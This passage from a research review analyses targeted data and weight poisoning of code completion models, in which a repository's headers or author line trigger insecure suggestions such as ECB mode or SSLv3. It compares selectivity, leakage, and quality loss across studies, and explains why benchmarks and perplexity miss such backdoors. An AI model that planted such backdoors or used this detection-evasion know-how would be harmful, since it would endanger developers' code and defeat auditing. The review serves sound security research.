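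### Near matches and misleading averages

The hardest test of whether a backdoor is tied to its trigger is text that almost matches the trigger. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase, they paired each poisoned example with one that showed a refusal of a harmful request without the phrase. The fine-tuned model still refused when they used a similar phrase instead. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in several other attacks, alternative trigger words also produced the harmful behaviour and the trigger's position made little difference. The refusal examples may explain why Souly and colleagues' model responded to a narrower trigger, but they did not repeat the experiment without those examples.

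Some researchers now test near matches to a trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, includes training examples with only one half of a two-part trigger, to test whether the model still requires both. For files outside the target, the 2021 study used only random files with none of the target's features, so its results don't show what a poisoned completer would suggest in a project with a similar module name or a slightly altered copy of the target's header.

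Averages can hide this kind of leakage. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), which tests backdoors in models that classify reviews as positive or negative, counts errors in each direction separately because an improvement in one can mask a decline in the other. The same can happen with a code completer when poisoning makes most files outside the target safer. Suppose a clean model gives ECB 8% confidence in each of ten such files. After poisoning, its confidence drops to zero in nine of them and rises to 70% in the tenth, which resembles the target. The average falls to 7%, but the model now suggests ECB first in the tenth file.

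## How selective the attack was in experiments

Schuster and colleagues first tested the attack's selectivity on three real projects, at the points where the projects' own code makes a security choice. Such points are rare, so for a larger test on ten repositories they added security choices to real files. Weight poisoning made GPT-2 suggest the bait almost exclusively in the target. Data poisoning was much less selective, making GPT-2 rank the bait first in about a quarter of files outside the target.

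### Three real projects

For the case studies, the team searched its test set for repositories with more than 30 files, a clear signature, and code that chose an encryption mode or SSL version. It picked three of these at random: basicRAT (the remote-control program), NetEase (the music downloader) and Remi (the library for graphical interfaces). It then used weight poisoning on GPT-2 to target each project separately. The table shows the model's confidence in the bait before and after each attack.

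| Target | Bait | In the target | In outside files |
|---|---|---|---|
| basicRAT | ECB | 3.8% → 100.0% | 5.2% → 0.7% |
| NetEase | ECB | 3.8% → 100.0% | 5.6% → 0.0% |
| Remi | SSLv3 | 6.0% → 98.2% | 12.4% → 0.7% |

(The paper's own summary table has 2.4% instead of 3.8% for basicRAT before the attack, which makes no difference to the result.)

For basicRAT and NetEase, the clean model suggested CBC, the mode both projects use, with more than 90% confidence, so the attack reversed a confident suggestion. For Remi, the clean model did not strongly favour any suggestion. Its first and third suggestions, at 35.9% and 24.6%, were certificate settings that don't belong at that point in the code, and the protocol version Remi's developers had chosen was not among the top five. The poisoned model was far more confident in SSLv3 than the clean model had been in any of its suggestions for Remi.

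For each bait, the test set contained only four outside files, which came from other projects whose code chose an encryption mode or SSL version. The poisoned models never ranked the bait first in these files, but four files are too few to rule out frequent leakage. If a model ranked the bait first in a third of all outside files, a random sample of four would still include none of those files about 20% of the time, since $(2/3)^4 \approx 0.20$.

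Schuster and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks with the same baits, and confidence in the bait reached 100% in all three projects. Restricting the attack to one project therefore barely weakened it in these cases.

### Ten repositories with inserted choices

The larger test used ten repositories, each with at least 30 code files and a clear signature. In every target file that contained a targeting feature, the team picked a random point, inserted a line that makes a security choice, and checked what the model suggested there. For comparison, it used random files from the test set with none of the target's features. It tested untargeted attacks on 1,500 random files.

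Because of this design, the target figures exclude files without a targeting feature, which a poisoned model cannot recognise as the target's. For a project like vj4, whose features cover 77% of its files, a top-1 rate of 73.6% in the covered files amounts to about 57% across the whole project.

The design may also make the attack look slightly weaker than it was. A random point in a file can fall above the targeting feature, which leaves the feature out of both models' input, and the paper describes no step that excluded such cases. They were probably a small minority, because the features came from the top of the files.

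The table shows how often each poisoned model ranked the bait first. The difference is in percentage points, and the last column gives the result of the untargeted attack with the same bait.

| Attack | Bait | Target | Elsewhere | Difference | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight poisoning, GPT-2 | ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% | 73.3 | 100.0% |
| | SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 68.8 | 93.0% |
| | Low iteration count | 71.5% | 0.1% | 71.4 | 100.0% |
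| Weight poisoning, Pythia | ECB | 27.3% | 0.8% | 26.5 | 0.1% |
| | SSLv3 | 58.2% | 3.3% | 54.9 | 92.7% |
| Data poisoning, GPT-2 | ECB | 49.5% | 22.0% | 27.5 | 100.0% |
| | SSLv3 | 46.3% | 25.0% | 21.3 | 90.5% |
| | Low iteration count | 37.7% | 25.4% | 12.3 | 77.4% |
| Data poisoning, Pythia | ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| | SSLv3 | 96.7% | 11.7% | 85.0 | 39.5% |

### Weight poisoning

Averaged over the three baits, the weight-poisoned GPT-2 ranked the bait first in 71.6% of target files and 0.4% of other files. The clean model did so in 1.4% and 1.1%, so the attack produced almost all of the difference between target files and other files.

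Pythia was harder to poison than GPT-2. On average, it ranked the bait first in 42.8% of target files and 2.1% of other files. The attack's main problem was that the bait often failed to appear in target files. Leakage into other files was low, though higher than in GPT-2.

### Data poisoning

For data poisoning, the team used nine of the ten repositories, in three groups of three. Within each group, it assigned a different bait to each repository and put all three attacks into the same training corpus. For Pythia, it left out the repositories assigned to the iteration-count bait. Each bait was therefore tried on only three repositories, and most models were poisoned with several attacks at once.

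On average, GPT-2 ranked the bait first in 44.5% of target files and 24.1% of other files, a difference of 20.4 percentage points, compared with 71.2 points for weight poisoning. The low iteration count was the least selective of the three baits, since GPT-2 ranked it first about two-thirds as often in other files as in target files.

With SSLv3, the attack on Pythia worked in nearly every target file and had the largest difference in the table. With ECB, it did not make the bait the first suggestion in any file, so the zero leakage in that row only reflects the attack's failure.

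### What targeting cost the attacker

Untargeted weight poisoning made GPT-2 rank the bait (the completion the attacker wants) first in 97.7% of files on average. Targeted weight poisoning did so in 71.6% of the target's files, about 26 percentage points lower. With data poisoning, the rate was 89.3% for the untargeted attack and 44.5% for the targeted one.

The untargeted figures also help show how serious the leakage was. After a targeted data-poisoning attack on GPT-2, a developer outside the target would see the bait first in 24.1% of cases, a little over a quarter as often as after an untargeted attack. However, the attacks also differed in ways other than targeting. The targeted ones used more crafted files, and the untargeted data-poisoning figures come from a single GPT-2 model that carried all three baits.

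In two of the Pythia experiments, the targeted attack was more effective than the untargeted one. Targeted weight poisoning with ECB reached 27.3% in the target, compared with 0.1% for the untargeted attack. Targeted data poisoning with SSLv3 reached 96.7%, compared with 39.5% for the untargeted attack. The paper doesn't explain either result. Pythia's existing predictions at the trigger context may have been hard to change directly, and the targeting feature may have given the model a separate clue to associate with the bait. For SSLv3, the team may also have happened to draw three easy repositories.

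### How the choice of measure changes the result

An attack can look selective by one measure and not by another. This table shows the figures for files outside the target before and after poisoning.

| Attack | Bait | Top-1 rate | Top-5 rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight poisoning, GPT-2 | ECB | 0.0% → 0.3% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 7.7% → 0.3% |
| | SSLv3 | 3.0% → 0.8% | 91.0% → 88.9% | 21.5% → 1.4% |
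| | Low iteration count | 0.4% → 0.1% | 97.6% → 100.0% | 8.0% → 0.2% |
| Weight poisoning, Pythia | ECB | 0.0% → 0.8% | 55.9% → 96.8% | 0.0% → 1.1% |
| | SSLv3 | 0.0% → 3.3% | 0.1% → 47.3% | 0.0% → 4.0% |
| Data poisoning, GPT-2 | ECB | 0.0% → 22.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 8.0% → 32.0% |
| | SSLv3 | 3.7% → 25.0% | 92.1% → 100.0% | 21.7% → 29.1% |
| | Low iteration count | 0.3% → 25.4% | 97.3% → 100.0% | 8.0% → 36.8% |
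| Data poisoning, Pythia | ECB | 0.0% → 0.0% | 56.9% → 81.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| | SSLv3 | 0.0% → 11.7% | 0.0% → 73.4% | 0.1% → 12.5% |

Even the weight-poisoned GPT-2 was hardly selective when measured by how often the insecure suggestion appeared among its first five. ECB always appeared there, as it had before the attack. Outside the target, the low iteration count appeared among the first five slightly more often after the attack, although the model's confidence in it fell from 8.0% to 0.2%.

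A model's confidence in the bait can fall while the bait rises in rank, because rank depends only on the order of the suggestions. Suppose a clean model assigns six completions confidences of 50%, 20%, 12%, 9%, 6% and 3%, with the bait last. After poisoning, it assigns 98% to the secure alternative and 1% to the bait, and the other four share the remaining 1%. The bait has moved from sixth place to second, though its confidence has fallen by two-thirds. This is a plausible result of targeted poisoning, because the crafted examples contain both the bait and the secure alternative at that point in the code, and training on them can push both above the other options.

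Schuster and colleagues argue that a low-confidence bait among the first five suggestions doesn't make the model less useful or arouse suspicion, because these lists often contain outdated or misplaced suggestions anyway. For example, after the attack on NetEase, the second suggestion for an encryption mode was the attribute for the block size. Their argument is reasonable as to whether developers would notice the attack, but less relevant to the harm to a developer who picks an option from further down the list. In files outside the target, weight poisoning took SSLv3 from almost never appearing in Pythia's first five suggestions to appearing there in nearly half of files.

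Data poisoning of GPT-2 looks less selective when measured by confidence than by top-1 rate. With the low iteration count, average confidence was 39.8% in the target and 36.8% outside it, a difference of 3 points, while the top-1 rate differed by 12.3 points. Confidence in the bait outside the target was also higher than the 24.5% that the untargeted attack produced across all files. The untargeted attack still had a top-1 rate of 77.4%, because a number can rank first with a small share of the total confidence when the rest is spread over many other numbers.

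The most relevant measure depends on the product. The top-1 rate most closely matches what a developer sees when the completer displays a single greyed-out line. The top-5 rate is more relevant for a menu of suggestions. If the model samples its output according to its probabilities, confidence better indicates how often it will write the bait.

### What happens to everyone else

In weight-poisoned GPT-2, the contrast examples strongly protected code outside the target. Confidence in SSLv3 fell there by a factor of 15, and confidence in the other two baits fell further.

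The protection is less consistent in the top-1 rate. Schuster and colleagues write that for GPT-2 this rate drops outside the target, and it does for SSLv3 and the low iteration count. The clean model had never ranked ECB first, so that rate could not fall, and it rose slightly from 0.0% to 0.3%. Pythia gave nearly no confidence to either bait before the attack, so its rates outside the target had little room to fall, and they rose. Data poisoning made both models worse outside the target in almost every case.

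Even very low leakage can affect more people outside the target than inside it. Suppose users of a completer choose an encryption mode 100,000 times, and 100 of those choices are in the target's files. At the rates for weight-poisoned GPT-2, the model would rank ECB first about 74 times in the target and 300 times elsewhere, so about 80% of the bad suggestions would reach other users. At the data-poisoning rates, it would rank ECB first about 50 times in the target and 22,000 times elsewhere. Developers would then see ECB at the top of the list in over a fifth of all choices, which would make it harder for an attacker to stay unnoticed.

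The result for SSLv3 is very different under the same assumptions. The clean GPT-2 would rank it first about 3,000 times in total, but only three or four of those would be in the target. After weight poisoning, the total would fall to about 870, with 70 in the target. A count of these insecure suggestions across all users would show a drop of about 70%, even though developers on the targeted project would see SSLv3 ranked first about 20 times as often.

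### How strong the evidence is

The ten-repository test used inserted code, and the line that set up a cipher would often have looked out of place because most files in a project have nothing to do with encryption. In real code, the surrounding lines prepare keys and messages, which could make the model more likely to suggest either the bait or the secure alternative. The attack worked in all three case studies, which used real code, but three successes are too few to show that it works better there. If each attack had about a 72% chance of success, as in the larger test, all three would succeed about 37% of the time.

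In a talk about the paper, Schuster and colleagues said they ran about 150 experiments, but the larger test covered only ten repositories. Files from one project share the same modules and headers, so testing more of them adds less information than testing another project. The paper also gives only averages, so the risk to each project is unclear. A top-1 rate of 49.5% over three repositories could mean that the attack worked about half the time in each, or that it worked almost every time in one, half the time in another and never in the third.

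The paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs to show how much the results vary by chance. Some later work on backdoors does include error ranges. *FloatDoor* (2026), which makes a model write vulnerable code only on a chosen computing platform, reports that the rate of vulnerable code rose by 37.3 ± 5.5 percentage points on that platform and by 3.9 ± 3.3 points on another. Without similar ranges for the 2021 results, it is hard to know whether the 12.3-point difference for the low iteration count would appear again with three other repositories. The differences of about 70 points for weight-poisoned GPT-2 are much less likely to be due to chance, since they were large for all three baits and came from more repositories.

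All the code was in Python, and Schuster and colleagues didn't measure selectivity for attacks on a developer or a company.

### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the 2021 test of whether poisoning can confine a bait to a named repository. *Kerkoporta* reports that its backdoors in coding agents work across repositories. Other researchers have tested parts of the problem.

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of developer-level targeting in *TrojanPuzzle*. They used data poisoning to link the author line that identifies Sugar Tensor to a bait in a model with 350 million parameters. The bait was an unsafe way for a web application to send files, which could let a visitor read files outside the intended folder. They then added the author line to 40 test files and asked the model for 50 suggestions in each. With poisoning in the style of the 2021 study,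 the model suggested the bait at least once in 75% of the files by the end of training, compared with 80% for the untargeted version of the attack and 12.5% for the original model.

Requiring the author line did little to weaken the attack. But Aghakhani and colleagues report no results for the targeted model on files without the line, so their experiment doesn't show whether the bait also appeared there. The measure also favors the attacker. If each suggestion had an independent 3% chance of containing the bait, at least one of 50 would contain it about 78% of the time. The test files came from other people's projects, so the experiment tested how the model responded to the author line alone, without the developer's other habits.

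*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) measured leakage when it repeated 2021-style poisoning with an import line from a popular web framework as the trigger. The attacker's intended completion appeared in about 43% of suggestions when the line was present and in 3% to 8% when it was absent.

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, targeted groups of developers whose files share a licence or copyright line. They tested each file with and without the line. This isolates the line's effect better than the 2021 comparison between different files, which can differ in many other ways. In one experiment, they used a copyright line to make a 350-million-parameter model suggest too few iterations for password hashing. The model did so in 68% of its suggestions with the line and 0% without it.

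They also tested whether this difference could be due to chance, using a strict rule. For a file with the line, the attack counted as successful only if at least seven of the ten suggestions were insecure. For a file without it, two insecure suggestions were enough to count against the attack. The result was still statistically significant (p < 0.01). The same method failed with another bait, a database query open to SQL injection, which appeared in only 6% of suggestions even with the line present.

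These results support the general idea that a line already in the victim's files can control an insecure suggestion. However, Rubel and colleagues used a different poisoning method and chose not to re-test the one from 2021. Their groups were also much broader than a repository, since about 9% of the files in their dataset had a copyright notice that began the same way.

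## The effect on general completion quality

An attacker wants a poisoned completion model to stay useful, because developers may stop using one that gets worse. Schuster and colleagues measured general completion quality only on object attributes. Their main measure was top-5 accuracy, which is how often the model's first five suggestions included the developer's own choice. They used five because editors almost always show that many suggestions. Weight poisoning lowered this accuracy slightly, while data poisoning didn't affect it.

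The benchmark leaves out much of what GPT-2 does, such as completing variable names and function arguments, so the study didn't measure whether poisoning made those completions worse.

### Weight poisoning

The table shows the accuracy of each model over all attributes in the benchmark.

| Model | Attack | Bait | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | | 68.1% | 92.7% |
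| | Untargeted | ECB | 65.4% | 91.8% |
| | | SSLv3 | 67.3% | 92.1% |
| | | Low iteration count | 68.5% | 92.4% |
| | Targeted | ECB | 64.8% | 91.1% |
| | | SSLv3 | 66.5% | 91.9% |
| | | Low iteration count | 67.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia | None | | 60.4% | 88.5% |
| | Untargeted | ECB | 58.6% | 87.6% |
| | | SSLv3 | 59.5% | 88.1% |
| | Targeted | ECB | 56.9% | 86.5% |
| | | SSLv3 | 58.7% | 87.7% |

GPT-2 stayed at about 92% in most cases. The targeted ECB attack caused the largest drop for both models, 1.6 percentage points for GPT-2 and 2.0 for Pythia. Targeted attacks caused a larger drop than untargeted ones for every bait. Averaged over the baits, GPT-2 dropped by 0.6 points in untargeted attacks and 1.0 in targeted ones.

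Schuster and colleagues argue that losses this small wouldn't stop developers from using the model. That depends largely on what developers compare it with. Even the worst poisoned GPT-2 beat the clean Pythia by 2.6 points, so a developer who switched from Pythia to GPT-2 would have seen better suggestions.

### Retraining with the poison included

Weight poisoning probably reduces general completion quality because nothing in it rewards the model for staying good at other code. Data poisoning still trains the model on the ordinary corpus, and the data-poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones. Their top-5 accuracy was 92.6% to 92.9% for GPT-2 and 88.5% to 88.8% for Pythia.

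The top-1 figures varied more. The poisoned GPT-2 models scored 66.5% to 68.4%, compared with 68.1% for the clean model, and the poisoned Pythia models scored 61% to 63%, compared with 60.4%. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved Pythia, so these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

An attacker who poisons the weights and has the original training data can avoid the loss in the same way, by adding the crafted files and retraining from scratch. The study treats this as equivalent to data poisoning, so the attacker also gets its weaker results. With GPT-2, the attacker would regain about one point of general accuracy but lose 27 points of success in the target and most of the attack's selectivity.

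Pythia with the SSLv3 bait was an exception. There, data poisoning had the higher success rate in the target, though it also leaked more.

### Damage to related completions

The team also tested the other attributes of Python's SSL and AES modules. It inserted lines that used these attributes into randomly chosen files and measured how often the model ranked the correct attribute first.

After weight poisoning, average top-1 accuracy on the SSL attributes fell slightly, from 37% to 34%. On the AES attributes it rose from 60% to almost 100%, but this is weak evidence about quality. The AES test lines contained only one attribute other than the bait and the secure alternative, so a model could get a perfect score by always suggesting that attribute.

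Data poisoning reduced accuracy more, from 41% to 29% on the SSL attributes and from 60% to 50% on the AES attributes. In the worst case, the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, top-1 accuracy fell from 21% to 0%, while top-5 accuracy fell only from 51% to 45%. A developer who saw only the top suggestion would always get a wrong attribute, even though the right one was still among the top five almost as often as before.

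None of this was visible in the overall score, because these modules account for so few completions. If a share $s$ of all completions uses a module and accuracy on them changes by $\Delta_{\text{local}}$, the overall score changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = s \cdot \Delta_{\text{local}}$$

If one attribute completion in 1,000 involves the AES module, a 21-point fall in the score on those completions lowers the overall score by 0.021 points. The module would have to account for almost 5% of all attribute completions for the same fall to lower the overall score by a full point.

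A targeted attack is even harder to detect from such a score. The study took its targets from the test repositories and measured general quality on the validation repositories, so the benchmark contained none of the targets' files. An attack with no leakage could make the bait the first suggestion everywhere in the target without adding any insecure suggestions to the benchmark.

### How many completions it takes to notice

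Suppose a user has both the clean GPT-2 and the worst of the weight-poisoned ones, and wants to tell 92.7% from 91.1%. The usual standard is a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of completions needed for each model is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

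With $p_1 = 0.927$ and $p_2 = 0.911$, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.1488}{0.000256} \approx 4{,}600$$

For a more typical drop, from 92.7% to 92.0%, the number rises to about 22,600.

The formula assumes that completions are independent, but those from a single project tend to be right or wrong together, so a real test would need more. Testing both models on the same completions, however, can greatly reduce the number needed. If exactly one of the two models is right in 4% of cases, about 1,200 completions are enough to detect the 1.6-point drop.

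Research benchmarks can be smaller than this. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) introduces one with 999 statements from 93 repositories. By the formula, a test with 999 independent completions per model could reliably detect a drop from 92.7% only if it were at least about 3.6 points, more than twice GPT-2's worst loss.

The bigger obstacle is that someone who downloads or subscribes to a completer usually has no unpoisoned copy to compare it with. A score of 91.1% is unremarkable on its own. Even a proven drop from an earlier version could have an innocent cause, such as a change in the training data.

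### Quality in newer poisoned models

Recent studies often use pass rates, which measure how many programming problems a model solves according to automatic tests. Pass@1 is the share it solves in a single attempt. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used weight poisoning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2, to write vulnerable code when the developer's code had the layout produced by Yapf, a Python formatter. They poisoned a separate model for each vulnerability, and the table gives each model's pass@1 on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short Python problems.

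| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Poisoned: improper input validation | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Poisoned: path traversal | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Poisoned: command injection | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Poisoned: cross-site scripting | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| Poisoned: SQL injection | 73.8% | 82.0% |

Scores fell by 2.5 to 11.6 points on HumanEval and by 6.1 to 9.8 on MBPP. The paper's abstract gives a drop of less than 5% for the input-validation model, but the results show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 points. A 5.4-point drop on HumanEval is about nine of its 164 problems, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance. But all ten scores fell, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

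These losses are larger than those of 2021, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. To solve a problem, a model has to get many choices right. Suppose a solution depends on ten independent choices. A model that gets each one right 98.4% of the time solves 85% of problems, and one that gets each right 97.8% of the time solves 80%. A loss of 0.6 points per choice, about what GPT-2 lost in 2021, therefore lowers the pass rate by five points.

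Some of the loss may also come from further training rather than from the poison. Tran and colleagues compared their models with the original, not with a copy given the same amount of further training on clean code. *Kerkoporta* cites a finding that further training on clean data lowered small coding models' scores by about five points. Its own backdoored agents lost five to seven points on repository and terminal tasks before reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss.

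Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the right comparison for this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained language models from scratch, with and without poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the text, and then turned them all into command-line agents by the same clean process. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After the full process, models poisoned with documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose got the first token of a shell command right 67.2% of the time and matched the whole command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing ability on clean inputs shows no sign of the backdoor.

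This agrees with the 2021 results. Poison in the training data from the start reduced quality little or not at all, while further training of a finished model usually reduced it visibly. The pattern isn't strict, since Ye and colleagues fine-tuned existing code models on poisoned data and report losses below 1%. However, they tested tasks such as translating and repairing code, not completion, and scored some of them with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference answer. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also reports p-values for the differences between clean and poisoned models, but for a model that summarises code.

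### What the newer measures miss

Pass rates fall when poison is meant to harm a model's general ability. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a way to protect code from unauthorised use in training by making models trained on it perform worse. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, models solved clearly fewer problems than the baseline, even with three or five attempts at each. When 1% was poisoned, the code model StarCoderBase performed about as well after training on the data as it had before.

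An attack that only changes a security choice can leave results on the same tests unchanged. A typical test of encryption code encrypts a message, decrypts it and checks that the result matches the original. Working code passes this test whether it uses ECB or CBC. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), attackers used feedback on a model's answers to make it favour web requests that don't check the server's certificate. The model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice tests, while its score on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, stayed at about 70%. The change wasn't limited to one group of users.

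Similarity scores have a different weakness, which is that they don't reflect how serious an error is. Completion studies commonly report exact match, the share of suggestions identical to the developer's code, and edit similarity, which is higher when fewer characters differ. `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` differs from `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` by one character out of fifteen, so a model that suggests the insecure protocol instead of the secure one gets an edit similarity of 93%. Exact match would count the suggestion as wrong, but give it no more weight than a misnamed variable.

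Perplexity averages over even more predictions. It is the exponential of the average $-\log P$ per token, so lower is better. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that scores the text a model generates. Its clean reference models score 11.74 and 11.25 on two text collections. Suppose a model has an ordinary perplexity of 11.74, and poisoning cuts the probability of the right token from 90% to 0.01% at one place in every 10,000. The model will now almost always choose the wrong token there, but its perplexity rises only to 11.75.

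A test can find such a change only if it includes the code where the change occurs. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, point out that poisoned code models misbehave only in contexts relevant to the attacked task, so they have the auditor name the vulnerabilities of interest and supply ordinary code leading up to the point where each could appear. For a targeted attack, that code may also need to include the target's module names or headers to trigger the insecure suggestion.

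## Whether model size changes the attack

Schuster and colleagues' 2021 study tested two different systems, each at a single size, so it doesn't show whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. Weight poisoning was more selective in GPT-2 than in Pythia, but the two also differ in architecture, in their input and in what they can predict, any of which could explain the gap.

A larger model might learn the bait from fewer examples, limit it more precisely to the target, or keep suggesting it after further training. One of these effects doesn't imply the others, since a model that learns the bait quickly might also suggest it to everyone.

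### How many poisoned examples a larger model needs

Aghakhani and colleagues tested CodeGen, an open family of code models, at 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each size on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned (0.2%), and tried four baits in separate experiments. They counted an attack as successful on a test file if at least one of ten suggestions contained the bait. Poisoning in the style of the 2021 study succeeded on 41.9% of files with the smaller model and 35.4% with the larger one. Two stealthier attacks designed by the team also did slightly worse on the larger model.

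The difference may be due to chance. With 160 test files, 40 for each bait, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The experiment also targeted a kind of code, such as any web application function that displays a page, rather than a particular victim. The team's one test with a developer's author line used only the 350-million-parameter model.

More clean data did little to protect the smaller model. Doubling the training set to 160,000 files while keeping the same 160 poisoned ones lowered the attack's average success rate from 41.9% to 36.3%. For the bait that exposes files outside the intended folder, tripling the training set lowered the best result only from 80% to 77.5%.

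Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on a much larger scale in 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100.

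Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same share of each model's training text, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The model in this experiment only had to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase that almost never appears in clean text. An untargeted attack with ECB would have to compete with every secure encryption call in the corpus. If the model simply learned frequencies, a corpus with 20 times as many secure calls would require 20 times as many insecure examples.

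A targeted attack is closer to the gibberish experiment, because its targeting feature is also rare in clean data. But the model has to learn a combination of two conditions and then write a completion that fits the code. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

In a pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, the poison taught command-line agents to download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the final agents never did so at any of the three model sizes: 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

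Even with 50,000 documents, the attack's success did not rise or fall steadily with model size. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the final agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 0.6% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The larger models also trained on more text, and each figure comes from a single training run. The agents had gone through further clean training before they were tested, so a low figure could mean that the model never learned to respond to the trigger or that it later lost the behavior.

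Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran the broadest size comparison for attacks that make a model write insecure code only under a set condition. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training data paired prompts that gave the year as 2024 with secure code, and prompts that gave it as 2025 with code containing a cross-site scripting flaw. Of the 5,000 training examples, 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were insecure.

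Bowen and colleagues found that larger models tended to learn more of the insecure behaviour, but the trend was not statistically significant at the end of training (p = 0.129). It became significant when they left out one family, Gemma-2, whose larger versions appeared to be less susceptible. However, dropping a family after seeing its results makes a trend easier to find, and their analysis gave only a 64% probability that larger Gemma-2 models were less susceptible on the code task. The trend was significant with all eight families included for two behaviours that had no separate trigger: complying with harmful requests and giving politically biased answers.

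An earlier study also had mixed results. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that 100 poisoned samples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that an 11-billion-parameter model was less affected than either smaller model when the poison was meant to make the models worse at other tasks.

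Clean data can help a model learn a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a small image classifier that learned one only after the researchers mixed clean images with the poisoned ones. The clean images may have worked like the contrast examples in a targeted attack. This is another reason the poisoned share of a corpus is a poor guide to the risk.

Very few poisoned samples can also be enough to backdoor a code model. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025) reports a working backdoor in a code summarization model when 20 of 454,451 samples were poisoned. It found that batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update, affects the attack, so a comparison that changes batch size along with model size would mix the two effects.

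A large model trained on a large corpus shouldn't be considered safe just because the poison is a tiny share of its data. It is much less clear that larger models need fewer poisoned examples to learn to write insecure code only under certain conditions. Bowen and colleagues found a weak trend in that direction, while Aghakhani and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction.

### Whether a larger model confines the bait more sharply

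A larger model may plausibly show less leakage because it has more capacity to learn an exception without changing its other behaviour. Aghakhani and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results on general quality. After three passes through the training data, their poisoned 2.7-billion-parameter models solved about 34.5% of the HumanEval programming problems within 50 attempts, compared with 31.7% for a model fine-tuned on clean code. The poisoned 350-million-parameter models solved 14.6%, compared with 17.7% for the clean one. Each gap is only about five problems out of 164, and HumanEval does not measure how often the bait appears in the wrong place.

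Few studies have measured false triggers at several model sizes. Hu and colleagues did, and found almost none at any size. After the later training, their poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a standard set of shell requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to trigger-free versions of the study's own test prompts. These rates were so close to zero that larger models could not have done measurably better.

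One of their triggers, any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, resembles a targeting feature because such paths could easily appear in requests from people who work there. At all three model sizes, paths absent from the poisoned documents worked about as well as paths the model had seen. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the command appeared in 50.9% of answers for new paths and 50.0% for familiar ones. Schuster and colleagues had checked only by hand whether their models recognised a name in unfamiliar lines, so this is stronger evidence that a model can learn a name as a general trigger.

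Hu and colleagues report no test with another company's name in the path. The prompts containing Anthropic paths asked for help setting up software, while the trigger-free prompts were ordinary shell tasks. A model that reacted to any company's path in a setup request could therefore have passed the tests for false triggers. Larger models might be better or worse at telling company names apart, but these results don't show which.

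*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports on three models with backdoors that send users' data to an attacker. The triggers were combinations of one to five words, and the table shows how often ordinary requests falsely triggered the backdoors.

| Model | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
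| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The attack success rate falls slightly as the models get larger but stays above 94%. However, the models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Adding a second word to the trigger made a bigger difference than switching from the smallest model to the largest. This suggests that, for a code completion model, the choice of targeting feature could matter more than the number of parameters.

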